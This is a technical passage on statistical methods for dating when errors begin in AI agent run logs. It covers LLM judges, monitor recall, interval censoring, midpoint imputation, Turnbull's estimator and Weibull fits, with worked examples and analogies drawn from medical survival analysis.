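Later judges have done better, though not by enough to replace human review. Rahman and colleagues tested six models on their TRAVERSE benchmark. The best found the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. Counting answers within three steps of the mistake raises the best results to 48.7% and 54.2%. On bioinformatics runs, which average only ten steps, the best judge was exactly right 63.2% of the time, but that figure is based on only 38 failed runs.

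The diagnostic tool in *TrajAudit* found the exact step in 52.0% of its 102 runs. Its task was easier in some ways, because it could read the failing test and the error output, and each run had only one failing test. It placed the mistake too late in 81% of its wrong answers, by 14.5 steps on average. Depending on the underlying model, its accuracy was between 19% and 26% when the mistake fell in the first fifth of the run, and between 54% and 57% when it fell near the middle. The low accuracy on early mistakes is a serious weakness because agents often make their decisive mistakes early.

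Judges tend to choose late steps because the consequences of a mistake are often easier to see than the mistake itself. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues call this "downstream contamination" in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). For example, an agent passes a plausible but wrong value to a tool, causing a series of error messages and failed retries. A method that scores each step separately may then identify the last retry as the mistake. Xia and colleagues found a similar pattern in multi-agent systems, where judges often blamed the agents that check results or look up information late in a run.

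Moving every answer earlier doesn't fix the problem. On runs of at most ten turns, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tried a scoring rule that favoured earlier steps, and accuracy rose only from 39.2% to 40.7%. Accuracy reached 47.6% when they used the model's attention patterns to trace suspicious steps back to the earlier steps they drew on.

The late bias makes a judge's answer more useful as an upper bound than as an exact date. If the 81% figure applies to the *TrajAudit* configuration that was right 52% of the time, about 39% of its answers were too late and 9% too early, so the true onset was at or before the named step in about 91% of runs. An analyst willing to accept errors in about one run in eleven could use the named step as the upper end of the interval. The named step doesn't help set the lower end, $L$, because in about 39% of runs the mistake happened before it.

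A judge can also do the bisection, by reading the log and saying which half contains the mistake. In *TrajAudit*, this method found the exact step in 11.8% of runs, compared with 24.5% when the model read the whole log at once. The runs averaged 52 steps, so locating one step takes about six halvings. A judge that picked the correct half 70% of the time would find the exact step in $0.7^6 \approx 12\%$ of runs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found that, with the same model, this method's accuracy ranged from 0.8% to 59.9% across datasets.

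Newer judges may be more accurate, and an analyst can measure a judge's bias on runs where the onset is known. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 such runs, all of which failed. Its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept those that then failed. But inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the collection has no runs in which the agent recovered from the inserted error and succeeded.

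### When a monitor stays silent

A *monitor* reads a run while it is in progress and raises an alarm if something seems wrong. A step without an alarm counts as verified good only if the monitor catches most errors.

Zhao and colleagues gave a monitor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of 600 runs, cut off at various points, and asked it whether each run had already passed lock-in, the point after which the agent never corrected course. Its *precision*, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 82%. Its *recall*, the share of locked-in runs it caught, was 18.2% when the monitor was given only the task's name and 28.8% when it was also given the main requirements. When the agent had ignored a requirement, recall was 3% without the requirements and 22% with them.

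Suppose there is a 50% chance that a run has locked in at some step. The monitor stays silent in 71.2% of locked-in runs and, assuming a false-alarm rate of 3%, in 97% of the others. After a silence, the chance that the run has locked in is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.712}{0.5 \times 0.712 + 0.5 \times 0.97} \approx 0.42 .$$

That the monitor didn't raise a flag lowers the chance that the run had already gone wrong only from 50% to 42%, so the step can't be treated as verified good. With 95% recall, the chance would have dropped to about 5%. The real monitor would probably be even worse at detecting onset, because it was checking for lock-in, and a run can go wrong well before that.

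The same caution applies to a judge that reads a complete run and finds no error. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 31.7% of the failed software runs in TRAVERSE. GPT-5.5 flagged 82.0%, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were correct. Before using either kind of "no error found" to set $L$, an analyst needs to know how often the judge misses errors of the type being studied.

### Checks that depend on the error

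Even accurate checks can bias the estimated rates if their timing depends on the error. Standard interval-censored methods assume *non-informative checking*, which means that, given everything already on record, the decision to check doesn't depend on whether the run is secretly wrong. If $H_t$ is the record up to step $t$ and $X_t$ is the true state after it, the condition is

$$P(\text{check after } t \mid H_t, X_t) = P(\text{check after } t \mid H_t).$$

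A test after every fifth step meets this condition. Bisection also meets it, because the results already recorded determine which state to test next.

If an agent tests more often when it sees signs of an error, the condition fails unless the record contains those signs. Suppose a batch of runs contains 1,000 states, 100 of them wrong, and the agent tests 60% of the wrong states but only 20% of the correct ones. Then 60 tests fail and 180 pass, a failure rate of 25%, although only 10% of all states are wrong. Among the 760 untested states, only 40 are wrong, or about 5%. The intervals from these tests are still valid, but a method that treats tested and untested steps alike will give biased estimates of the rates. The bias can also go the other way if an overconfident agent stops testing when it has made a mistake.

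Agents sometimes check heavily after things have gone wrong. In 28% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent spent most of its steps after lock-in on checks that could no longer change the outcome. This doesn't show that the agents checked because they suspected a mistake, since an agent may also test its work because it thinks it has finished.

The safest solution is to set $L$ only from checks the analyst schedules, either at steps fixed before the run or at randomly chosen saved states afterwards. The right spacing depends on the rates and on the resources each check takes. The agent's own failed tests still count as surfacing. Leaving out its passed tests makes the intervals wider, but the timing of the remaining checks no longer depends on what the agent suspected.

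## How a guessed onset step distorts error and recovery rates

The counting formulas for $\hat\varepsilon$ and $\hat\rho$ require the exact step at which the run went wrong, but an onset interval gives only a range. The usual shortcut is *imputation*, or choosing one step and treating it as the observed onset. HIV researchers did the same with infection dates, because a positive test shows only that the infection came earlier. Some used the date of diagnosis, and others used the midpoint between the last negative test and the first positive one. Law and Brookmeyer examined the midpoint rule for HIV data in 1992, and *Penalized Likelihood‐Based Estimation of Stratified Semiparametric Cox Models Under Partly Interval Censoring* still describes it as the common workaround. In an agent log, the corresponding choices are the surfacing step, the last verified-good step and the midpoint between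 them.

### One hundred errors, dated four ways

Suppose a batch of logs contains 100 errors, and steps are counted from the start of the correct stretch before each error. On average, the last passed check is at step $L = 4$ and the onset is at step $T = 8$. The error then stays hidden for 10 steps, surfacing at step $R = 18$, and the agent repairs it 5 steps later, at step 23.

With the true onsets, the 100 errors occur in 800 steps that began in the correct state, so $\hat\varepsilon = 100/800 = 0.125$. The 100 recoveries occur in 1,500 steps that began in error, so $\hat\rho = 100/1500 \approx 0.067$. The runs spend 15 of every 23 steps in error. The other rows of the table use the same logs with a different onset.

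| Onset dated to | Correct steps per error | Steps in error | $\hat\varepsilon$ | $\hat\rho$ | Share of steps in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True onset (step 8) | 8 | 15 | 0.125 | 0.067 | 65% |
| Surfacing (step 18) | 18 | 5 | 0.056 | 0.20 | 22% |
| Last verified-good step (step 4) | 4 | 19 | 0.25 | 0.053 | 83% |
| Midpoint (step 11) | 11 | 12 | 0.091 | 0.083 | 52% |

If the guessed onset is $d$ steps too late on average, then

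$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{1}{8+d}, \qquad \hat\rho = \frac{1}{15-d}, \qquad \text{share in error} = \frac{15-d}{23}.$$

A late guess makes the agent look more reliable and quicker to recover than it is, and an early guess does the opposite. In this example, the error surfaces 10 steps after its onset, and the last verified-good step is 4 steps before the onset. That step can't itself be the onset, because a check passed after it. Using step 5, the earliest step in the interval, still gives an error rate that is too high (0.20) and a recovery rate that is too low (0.056).

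The midpoint can be wrong in either direction. If the last passed check comes $g$ steps before the onset and the error surfaces $h$ steps after it, the midpoint is late by

$$d = \frac{h-g}{2},$$

which is $(10-4)/2 = 3$ steps in the example. In the directory run, where $g = 2$ and $h = 21$, it is 9.5 steps late. But suppose an agent works correctly for 200 steps with no checks before making the same kind of mistake. The midpoint is then 95 steps too early, so the estimated error rate is 0.0095 when the true rate is 0.005, and the estimated recovery rate is 0.009 when the true rate is 0.067.

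Dating errors to when they surface biases the error rate less for such a reliable agent. The estimate would be $1/210 \approx 0.0048$, only 5% too low, because the rule adds just ten steps to 200. The recovery rate would still be three times too high. As agents make fewer mistakes, the bias in $\varepsilon$ becomes small while the bias in $\rho$ stays the same.

The surfacing rule can also distort comparisons between agents. Suppose a second agent makes and repairs mistakes exactly like the one in the table but has better tests, so its errors surface after 2 steps instead of 10. The rule gives it an error rate of $1/10 = 0.10$, nearly twice the first agent's 0.056, so the better tests appear to have caused more errors even though both true rates are 0.125. Both agents get the same recovery rate of 0.20, although the second agent's errors last 7 steps instead of 15.

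### Recovery from onset and recovery once noticed

If the agent notices each error when it surfaces, 0.20 is its recovery rate once it has noticed. This rate is useful for comparing repair strategies or deciding how many steps to allow after an error message. The rate of 0.067 from onset describes how long a mistake lasts altogether, so it is the one to use for predicting how much of a run is wrong, or how much work an agent builds on a false assumption. In the example, the agent repairs nothing during the 1,000 hidden steps and makes 100 repairs in the 500 surfaced ones. The rate from onset is therefore an average of the two phases:

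$$\frac{1000 \times 0 + 500 \times 0.20}{1500} \approx 0.067 .$$

Developers might choose different improvements depending on which rate they use. If an agent repaired every surfaced error in a single step, its recovery rate measured from surfacing would be perfect, but its errors would still last 11 steps. Halving the hidden phase instead would shorten errors to 10 steps, even with no improvement in repair.

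In the example, the agent repairs every error, which real agents don't do. If only 60 of the 100 errors were repaired and the other 40 lasted just as long before their runs stopped, the recovery rate would be 0.04 per step counted from onset and 0.12 counted from surfacing, still three times as high. The denominator should include the steps spent on unrepaired errors. Zhao and colleagues call an error unrecoverable only because they saw no recovery, and they don't claim that recovery was impossible. In survival analysis, the recovery time for such an error is called right-censored.

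There is one case where counting from surfacing gives the right recovery rate from onset. Suppose an agent has the same chance $\rho$ of removing an error at every step, whether or not the error has surfaced. Let $W$ be the number of steps from onset to recovery. For an error that surfaces after $s$ steps and is still there, the chance that it lasts more than $k$ further steps is

$$P(W > s+k \mid W > s) = \frac{(1-\rho)^{s+k}}{(1-\rho)^{s}} = (1-\rho)^{k},$$

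which is the same as for a new error. Geometric waiting has no memory, so the hidden steps can be left out without changing the average. In the example, a constant rate of 0.067 would mean 15 more steps from surfacing to repair. The agent needs only 5, because its recovery rate jumps from zero to 0.20 when the error surfaces. The bias in $\rho$ therefore depends on how seldom agents repair what they haven't noticed, and the annotation studies gave mixed evidence on that.

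The estimated error rate would still be too low with a constant $\rho$, because some errors would disappear before anyone saw them. With $\rho = 0.067$ throughout and a 10% chance per step that a remaining error surfaces, silent repair would remove about 42 of the 100 errors. The surfacing rule would then give an error rate of 0.041, even further below the true 0.125.

The argument also holds only if all errors are about equally hard to repair. Suppose half have a recovery rate of 0.3 and half a rate of 0.03, again with a 10% chance of surfacing. Agents fix most of the easy errors while they are still hidden, so the hard ones make up about 80% of those that surface. The estimated recovery rate is then 0.037 counting from surfacing, compared with 0.055 counting from onset for all errors. Here the surfacing rule makes recovery look too slow, even though noticing an error doesn't affect how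 quickly it is repaired.

### What the wrong rate does to a forecast

Wang and colleagues illustrate why recovery matters with a model in which a run is in one of three states: clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails irreversibly with probability 0.05 or returns to the clean state with probability $r$. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates from agents.

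With $r = 0$, every contaminated run eventually fails. With $r = 0.25$, recovery comes before failure in $0.25/(0.25+0.05)$, or about 83%, of cases. After 100 steps, the chance that a run has avoided irreversible failure rises from about 0.1 to about 0.6, and the chance that it is clean rises from about 0.05 to about 0.6. With fast recovery, almost all surviving runs are therefore clean.

In the model, $r$ is the recovery rate counted from the moment of contamination, so the rate from onset is the right one to use. With the two rates from the 100-error example and the other probabilities unchanged, the model gives a 100-step survival of 0.36 for the rate from onset ($r = 0.067$) and 0.59 for the rate from surfacing ($r = 0.20$). Using the rate from surfacing would therefore greatly overestimate how many runs survive.

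A single recovery rate from onset is still a simplification, because it allows recovery while the error is hidden. We can add a hidden state in which the agent never repairs errors and they surface with probability 0.10 per step. If the agent then repairs surfaced errors with probability 0.20 and the risk of failure is 0.05 in both phases, 100-step survival is 0.33. The averaged rate gives nearly the same survival, so most of the error in the 0.59 forecast comes from ignoring the hidden phase.

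### When the state labels decide the answer

An analyst can impute the onset without meaning to, through the choice of states. TraceToChain, the clustering software from *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, builds its states from visible features such as the type of tool, a retry flag or an error code. With $c_{ij}$ moves from state $i$ to state $j$, $c_i$ exits from $i$ in total and $m$ states, the estimated probability is

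$$\hat Q_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{c_i+m+2}.$$

The added constants keep a move that never occurred in the data from getting a probability of zero. They hardly matter when each state has hundreds of steps.

Suppose an analyst treats the states named "retry" and "error parse" as the error state. Steps with hidden mistakes fall into the other states, so all 18 steps before the error message in the example count as correct. The estimated error rate is then about 0.056 and the recovery rate about 0.20, the same as when every onset is dated to the step where the error surfaces. The software would also report a 95% interval of about 0.17 to 0.24 for that recovery rate, because it computes intervals as if the state labels were known.

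*Measuring the Unmeasurable* states that the fitted chain isn't meant to recover every hidden state. The chain's close match to held-out runs doesn't show that it can, because those runs were synthetic. For each of seven frameworks, a known Markov chain generated 400 runs, half for fitting and half for testing. The visible features in these runs identified the true state apart from some noise, which such features can't do when an error is hidden.

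The software checks its own fit in two ways. It compares predicted and observed times to success, and it tests whether also knowing the previous state would improve the predictions. With enough data, the second test might detect a hidden phase, because a run that has just recovered is less likely to show an error at the next step than one that has looked normal for a while. Rejecting the fit wouldn't reveal when the errors began, though, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests hidden Markov models as one possible next step.

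Scoring against a fixed reference run can distort recovery in the other direction. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty et al., 2026) tested five open-weight models on chains of up to eight tool calls. Each tool transformed a number using constants the model couldn't see, and the result determined the next correct call. After one wrong call, a model couldn't work out the numbers in the reference run, so exact matching marked every later call as wrong, even if the model handled its own numbers correctly.

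None of the 580 wrong steps that had a successor led back to the reference run. Only 0.0058 such returns were expected by chance, so the scoring rule explains the zero recovery rate. Under that rule, a model that corrected itself 20% of the time would have looked the same as one that never did.

Noorain and colleagues also fitted a model with a "severity" parameter, the share of its usual accuracy that an agent loses after an earlier mistake. Under exact matching, severity must be 1, because no step after a mistake can be correct. The fit nevertheless returned 0.92 for one agent and 0.73 for another, and both reported 89% intervals exclude 1. The standard diagnostics for the fitting algorithm found no problems, but they check whether the algorithm has explored the model properly and can't show whether the data determine the parameter.

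When they instead gave credit for any call that continued correctly from the number the agent actually had, severity fell to 0.15 and 0.32. The intervals are wide and the result comes from only two small models, but the change in scoring required no new runs. Under the new scoring, however, a high score no longer means the agent completed the task.

### Simulations from medicine

Guessing the midpoint works well when doctors schedule visits in advance and the disease is rare, as is common in medicine. Onset is then about equally likely to fall anywhere between two visits, so the errors in the guessed dates largely cancel out. The same would hold for an agent with an error rate of 0.02 and a check every 10 steps. Leaving recovery aside, the midpoint rule gives 0.0201 for that agent, but it gives 0.105 when the error rate is 0.125 and checks come every 14 steps, because onset tends to fall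 early in the interval when errors are frequent.

*On Window Mean Survival Time With Interval‐Censored Data* reports a case where the midpoint does well. The simulations estimated average survival time within part of a trial and compared the midpoint with Turnbull's method, which uses the whole interval. Even when the risk of death rose steeply towards the end, the two had almost identical mean squared errors, although the midpoint had more bias. Larger samples reduced the bias of both methods, but did little to reduce the bias from placing each event at the right-hand end of its interval, which is equivalent to dating an agent's error to the step where it surfaced.

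Some quantities don't depend on the exact time of onset. *Estimation of colorectal adenoma recurrence with dependent censoring* found that midpoint imputation gave an unbiased estimate of the share of patients whose growths had returned by the end of a trial, provided censoring was independent of recurrence. Estimates for earlier times could be biased. Similarly, the share of agent runs that contain a known error by the last step is the same whichever step we choose as the onset.

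The results are worse when the aim is to identify what raises the risk. *Data-driven simulations to assess the impact of study imperfections in time-to-event analyses* tested how well each rule estimated the effect of recent benzodiazepine use, with 1,000 simulated samples per scenario. Whenever the drug raised the risk, both the midpoint and the right-hand end underestimated its effect, and the right-hand end was always worse. When the drug multiplied the risk by 2 or 2.5, the midpoint estimate was closer to the true effect in two thirds of samples. When the drug had no effect, neither rule was biased.

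A likely reason is that "recent use" changes over time, so a misdated event gets matched to the wrong exposure. An analyst studying whether summarizing the context causes mistakes would have the same problem. If a mistake began just after the summary but surfaced ten steps later, an analyst who dated it to the later step would attribute it to whatever the agent was doing then.

The largest midpoint biases come from *Semiparametric accelerated failure time models with time-varying covariates under partly interval censoring*, which estimated three regression coefficients in 200 simulated samples of 100 subjects. In one setting, using the midpoint gave biases of −0.48, 0.45 and 0.25, while a method that used the full intervals gave −0.004, −0.05 and −0.11. The coefficients measure effects on survival time, so the sizes of these biases don't carry over to error rates per step, but they show that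 midpoint estimates can be badly biased even when some event times are known exactly.

Medical studies also miss cases entirely when a patient develops a disease and dies before the next visit. Bercu, Guilloux and colleagues (2025), in *A regularized multi-state model for covariate selection with interval-censored survival data*, discuss this problem for dementia, where visits may be two or three years apart. A common approach sets onset at the midpoint between visits for diagnosed patients and treats everyone else as healthy until their last visit. Earlier work they cite found that this biases estimates of both incidence and the effects of risk factors.

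In their own simulations, a model that ignored interval censoring predicted illness less well and tended to mistake factors associated with death for factors associated with illness. Similarly, a feature that makes agent runs end early could appear to affect how often agents make mistakes when it only affects how many mistakes are noticed before the run ends.

HIV researchers often limited their analysis to people whose infection date was known to within a narrow interval. This reduces the error in each guessed date but can discard much of the data. In agent logs, the same restriction would also favour errors that surfaced quickly, because a short hidden phase makes the interval narrower. The estimated recovery rate from onset would then probably be too high.

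### Why the standard errors are too small

A *standard error* measures how much an estimate would vary between samples. The usual formula for an error rate, $\sqrt{\hat\varepsilon(1-\hat\varepsilon)/N}$ with $N$ steps at risk, assumes that the analyst observed every onset. In the 100-error example, the midpoint rule gives $\hat\varepsilon = 0.091$ and $N = 1100$, so the standard error is 0.0087. The 95% interval runs from 0.074 to 0.108 and excludes the true rate of 0.125.

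The formula leaves out two kinds of uncertainty about the onset dates. One is random scatter. If each onset were equally likely to be any of the 14 steps in its interval, the average onset across 100 errors would vary by only about 0.4 steps, which adds little to the standard error. We also don't know where in their intervals onsets usually fall, and this uncertainty doesn't average out over more errors. If they all came at the earliest possible step, the error rate would be 0.20, and if they all came at surfacing, it would be 0.056. Collecting 10,000 errors instead of 100 would shrink the reported interval to 0.089–0.093, but both extremes would still be possible.

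In the regression simulations with the large midpoint biases, the reported standard errors were 20%, 39% and 27% smaller than the actual variation between samples. The 95% intervals for the first two coefficients never contained the true value. Bias was the main reason, since intervals based on the actual variation would still have contained it only 0.5% and 0% of the time. The full-interval method also understated the standard error for the second coefficient, by 23%, and its 95% interval contained the true value only 80.5% of the time.

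Midpoint imputation doesn't always understate standard errors. *Estimation of colorectal adenoma recurrence with dependent censoring* warns that it can, but the paper's simulations didn't show this. They estimated the recurrence rate at the end of the trial, which depends little on the exact dates.

An analyst who has to impute the onset step can guard against distortion by calculating the rates at both ends of the onset interval and reporting the range. In the example, that range is 0.056 to 0.20 for both the error rate and the recovery rate from onset. It is wide, but it contains both true rates, whereas the 95% interval around the midpoint estimate of the error rate does not contain the true error rate.

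## Estimating when errors begin from intervals

Calculating the rates at both ends of every interval is safe, but the resulting range is often too wide to be useful. A likelihood uses the whole interval and can give a much more precise estimate. The simplest case is the first onset in each run, when an error persists until a check finds it, so $R$ is the first failed check. Runs that recover and fail again need a model of both states. The timing of the checks must not depend on whether the run contains an undetected error.

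Let $F(t) = P(T \le t)$ be the probability that a run has gone wrong by step $t$. A run with its onset in steps $L+1$ to $R$ contributes $F(R) - F(L)$ to the likelihood, and a run still correct at its last check contributes $1 - F(L)$. For independent runs, we multiply these together:

$$\mathcal{L}(F) = \prod_{\text{found wrong}} \left[F(R_i) - F(L_i)\right] \prod_{\text{still correct}} \left[1 - F(L_i)\right].$$

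The estimate then depends on which shapes we allow for $F$.

### A constant error rate

Suppose an analyst checks 100 runs once, after step 10, and finds 40 of them wrong. With a constant error rate, $F(10) = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^{10}$, so the likelihood is

$$\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^{10}\right]^{40}\left[(1-\varepsilon)^{10}\right]^{60}.$$

It is largest when the model's share of wrong runs equals the observed share of 0.4, which gives

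$$\hat\varepsilon = 1 - 0.6^{1/10} \approx 0.050 .$$

Choosing one step for all 40 onsets gives these estimates instead:

| Onset placed at | Steps at risk | $\hat\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 400 + 600 | 0.040 |
| Step 1 | 40 + 600 | 0.0625 |
| Middle of steps 1–10 (5.5) | 220 + 600 | 0.049 |

Taking step 5, halfway between $L = 0$ and $R = 10$, would give 0.050.

The midpoint works here because the error rate is low compared with the length of the interval. At 5% per step, an onset at step 10 is still 63% as likely as one at step 1, so onsets spread fairly evenly. Among runs that go wrong by step 10, the average onset is

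$$\frac{1}{\hat\varepsilon} - \frac{10 \times 0.6}{0.4} \approx 5.1,$$

only 0.4 steps before the midpoint. The 60 correct runs also supply about three quarters of the steps at risk, and they involve no guessing.

We can also reach the likelihood estimate by refining the midpoint guess. Under the midpoint's rate of 0.0488, the average onset is 5.09. Replacing 5.5 with 5.09 gives $40/(40 \times 5.09 + 600) \approx 0.0498$, and repeating the process hardly changes the result. This is the *expectation-maximization* (EM) algorithm, which fills in missing data with their expected values under the current estimate, re-estimates, and repeats.

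If the rate is constant, not knowing when each error began barely increases the standard error of $\hat\varepsilon$, which is about 0.0078, compared with 0.0077 if the analyst knew every onset exactly. But a single check can't test whether the rate is constant, because any curve with $F(10) = 0.4$ has the same likelihood, including one in which every error happens at step 1.

### Turnbull's estimator

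Turnbull (1976), in *The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data*, showed how to estimate $F$ without assuming a shape for it. The method first finds the steps that can carry probability and then divides the probability among them. Take five runs:

| Run | What the checks show | $L$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Onset in steps 1–4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | Onset in steps 3–6 | 2 | 6 |
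| 3 | Onset in steps 5–8 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | Onset in steps 7–10 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | Still correct after step 8 | 8 | none |

The intervals of possible onset start at steps 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the closed intervals end at steps 4, 6, 8 and 10. A cell runs from a start to an end with no other start or end between them. The four cells are therefore steps 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–10.

The maximum likelihood estimate assigns zero probability to every other step. Steps 1 and 2 are possible onsets only for run 1, while steps 3 and 4 are possible for runs 1 and 2. Moving probability from steps 1–2 to steps 3–4 therefore raises run 2's contribution to the likelihood without changing run 1's. Similarly, steps after 10 are possible only for run 5, while steps 9 and 10 are possible for runs 4 and 5. An estimate of zero for steps 1–2 doesn't mean that agents never make mistakes there.

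With $p_1$ to $p_4$ for the probabilities of the four cells, the likelihood is

$$p_1\,(p_1+p_2)\,(p_2+p_3)\,(p_3+p_4)\,p_4 .$$

The EM algorithm starts with equal probabilities of 0.25. It then divides each run among the cells in its interval, in proportion to their current probabilities:

| Run | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
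| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| New probability (total ÷ 5) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

In the second round, run 2 contributes $0.3/(0.3+0.2) = 0.6$ to steps 3–4 and 0.4 to steps 5–6. Run 3 still splits evenly, and run 4 contributes 0.4 to steps 7–8 and 0.6 to steps 9–10. The totals are 1.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.6, so the new probabilities are 0.32, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.32.

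Because the runs are symmetrical, $p_1 + p_2$ stays at 1/2. At the limit, another round changes nothing, so $p_1 = (1 + 2p_1)/5$, which gives $p_1 = 1/3$. The four probabilities are then 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Turnbull calls an estimate *self-consistent* if another round leaves it unchanged, and shows that the maximum likelihood estimate is always self-consistent.

*From Risk Sets to Martingales* (Cui, 2022) gives a way to check whether an estimate maximizes the likelihood. For each cell, the check sums $1/P_i$ over the runs whose intervals contain it, where $P_i$ is the estimated probability of run $i$'s interval. The estimate maximizes the likelihood if no sum exceeds the number of runs. Here the $P_i$ are 1/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 1/3, so every cell has a sum of $3 + 2 = 5$, the number of runs. For steps 1–2, which only run 1 covers, the sum is 3, so moving probability there would lower the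 likelihood.

### What the intervals leave open

Each run's interval contains all of a cell or none of it, so the likelihood is the same however the 1/3 in steps 3–4 is divided between the two steps. The estimate of $F$ is 1/3 after step 4, 1/2 after step 6 and 2/3 after step 8, but $F(3)$ could be anything from 0 to 1/3, and the mean onset could be anywhere from step 6 to step 7. More runs with the same intervals wouldn't show how the probability is divided within a cell, but a check after step 3 would split the first cell.

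*Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* (2026) keeps this ambiguity in its results and adds a margin for the next observation. The method multiplies each cell's probability by $n/(n+1)$ and lets the remaining $1/(n+1)$ fall anywhere. With five runs, the probability that a sixth is still correct is between 0.56 and 1 after step 3 and between 0.42 and 0.58 after step 6. The margin is a convention, and with only five runs it is much smaller than the sampling error.

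Onset time can also be a predictor, for example of a run's total cost. The cost then gives information about when the error began, and *Semiparametric estimation of GLMs with interval-censored covariates via an augmented Turnbull estimator* (2026) extends the self-consistency equations to use that information. The likelihood still doesn't determine the shape of the onset distribution within the intervals that have positive probability.

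Run 5 was correct after step 8 and could have gone wrong at step 9, at step 50 or never. The estimator places it entirely in steps 9–10 because run 4 could also have gone wrong there. $F$ then reaches 1 at step 10, which implies that every run goes wrong by that step, although there is no evidence that run 5 ever did.

If run 5 had instead passed its last check after step 10, its share of 1/5 would go to an open-ended cell starting at step 11. The curve would stop at 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 could not be assigned to particular steps and might include runs that never go wrong. Steps 3–4 and 7–8 would then have probability 0.4 each, and steps 5–6 would have none. With only five runs, two more correct steps in one run can change the whole estimate.

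This second version also makes the EM algorithm slow. After $k$ rounds, steps 5–6 still have probability $0.8/(k+3)$. If the algorithm stops once no probability changes by more than 0.0001, it stops after 87 rounds with this probability at 0.009, although the correct value is zero. Turnbull gives a similar example but considers such cases exceptional. In *Estimation of the incubation time distribution* (Groeneboom, 2023), a study of the delay between infection and symptoms, EM is "excruciatingly slow", so Groeneboom instead uses an algorithm that works with a small set of points and removes unnecessary ones.

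Turnbull's method can also handle truncation, such as when a team saves only runs whose errors began by step 10. Each run's likelihood contribution becomes $[F(R)-F(L)]/F(10)$, because a run is in the data only if its error began by then. These data can be used to estimate how onsets are distributed within the first ten steps, but not how many runs go wrong in those steps.

*Nonparametric maximum likelihood estimation for survival data* (Belzile, 2026) gives working code for Turnbull's algorithm in the R package *longevity*. The user supplies a list of left ends and a list of right ends, with infinity as the right end for runs still correct. *An R Package for Modelling Excess Lifetimes* (2023) uses intervals that exclude the left end and include the right, which matches an onset after $L$ and no later than $R$. If the software includes both ends, the analyst should enter $L+1$ as the left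 end. Otherwise, the interval for run 3 would include an error at step 4, even though the run passed a check after that step.

### Choosing a shape when errors come early

A constant rate may fit badly if errors cluster early in the run. Suppose an analyst checks 100 runs after steps 5, 10 and 20, and finds 29 wrong at the first check, 10 more at the second and 11 more at the third. The other 50 are still correct.

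One alternative is the Weibull distribution,

$$F(t) = 1 - \exp\{-(t/s)^k\},$$

where $s$ sets the time scale and $k$ the shape. The error rate is constant if $k = 1$, falls over the run if $k < 1$ and rises if $k > 1$. Another is a piecewise-constant rate, which has a separate $\varepsilon$ for each stretch of steps. Maximum likelihood gives:

| Form | Share wrong by steps 5, 10 and 20 | Error rate at step 1 | Share still correct after step 100 |
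|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.17, 0.32, 0.54 | 0.038 | 0.02 |
| Weibull ($k \approx 0.51$) | 0.29, 0.39, 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Piecewise constant | 0.29, 0.39, 0.50 | 0.066 | 0.10 |
| Nonparametric | 0.29, 0.39, 0.50 | 0 to 0.29 | 0 to 0.50 |

The constant-rate model predicts about 17 errors by step 5, but the first check found 29. It then predicts too many errors after step 5. Twice the difference in log-likelihood between the Weibull and constant fits is 14.6, well above the usual 5% threshold of 3.84 for one extra parameter.

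The other three forms fit the data almost equally well but disagree wherever there are no checks. A Weibull rate with $k < 1$ is always highest at the first step, so the fit gives a 14% error rate there, twice the piecewise estimate. There are no checks before step 5 to show which is right. Predictions for step 100 vary even more, and the piecewise figure depends on the rate for steps 11–20 continuing unchanged.

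For most agent logs, a piecewise-constant rate with breaks at common check steps is a good starting point. In the example, it gives error rates of 0.066, 0.030 and 0.020 for the three stretches, without imposing a trend within any of them. The Weibull is more useful when there are few runs with scattered checks. Groeneboom points out that there is no particular reason to prefer the usual families, such as the Weibull, for incubation times, and the same is true of agent errors. In his simulations, the parametric and nonparametric estimates were both centred on the true value, but the nonparametric one varied more. The comparison favoured the parametric estimate because he had generated the data from the family it assumed.

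Mixing easy and hard tasks can produce a Weibull shape below 1 even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Ruiqi Zhao simulated tasks that varied in difficulty but each had a constant error rate, and a Weibull fit returned a shape of 0.53, almost the same as the 0.51 here. Zhao also proves that, in a model where difficulty multiplies a task's Weibull hazard, the fitted shape is only a lower limit on the shape within tasks.

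Running each task twice can distinguish between the two explanations. If each task has its own constant error rate, two runs of ten steps carry the same risk as one run of twenty, so the probability that both are correct after step 10 equals the probability that one is correct after step 20, which is 0.50 in the example. If all tasks are equally hard and the error rate falls during a run, the two runs are independent and the probability is $0.61^2 \approx 0.37$. Zhao recommends comparing runs from different batches, because a shared infrastructure problem could make runs in the same batch fail together.

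Zhao analysed whole-task results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found no clear evidence for any model that the hazard falls within a task. For five frontier models in an older data release, the evidence pointed against a constant or falling hazard, but only under assumptions that the data can't verify. The METR results record only whether each run succeeded. Logs with several checks per run would be better suited to testing how the hazard changes within a task, because they follow the same run at several points.

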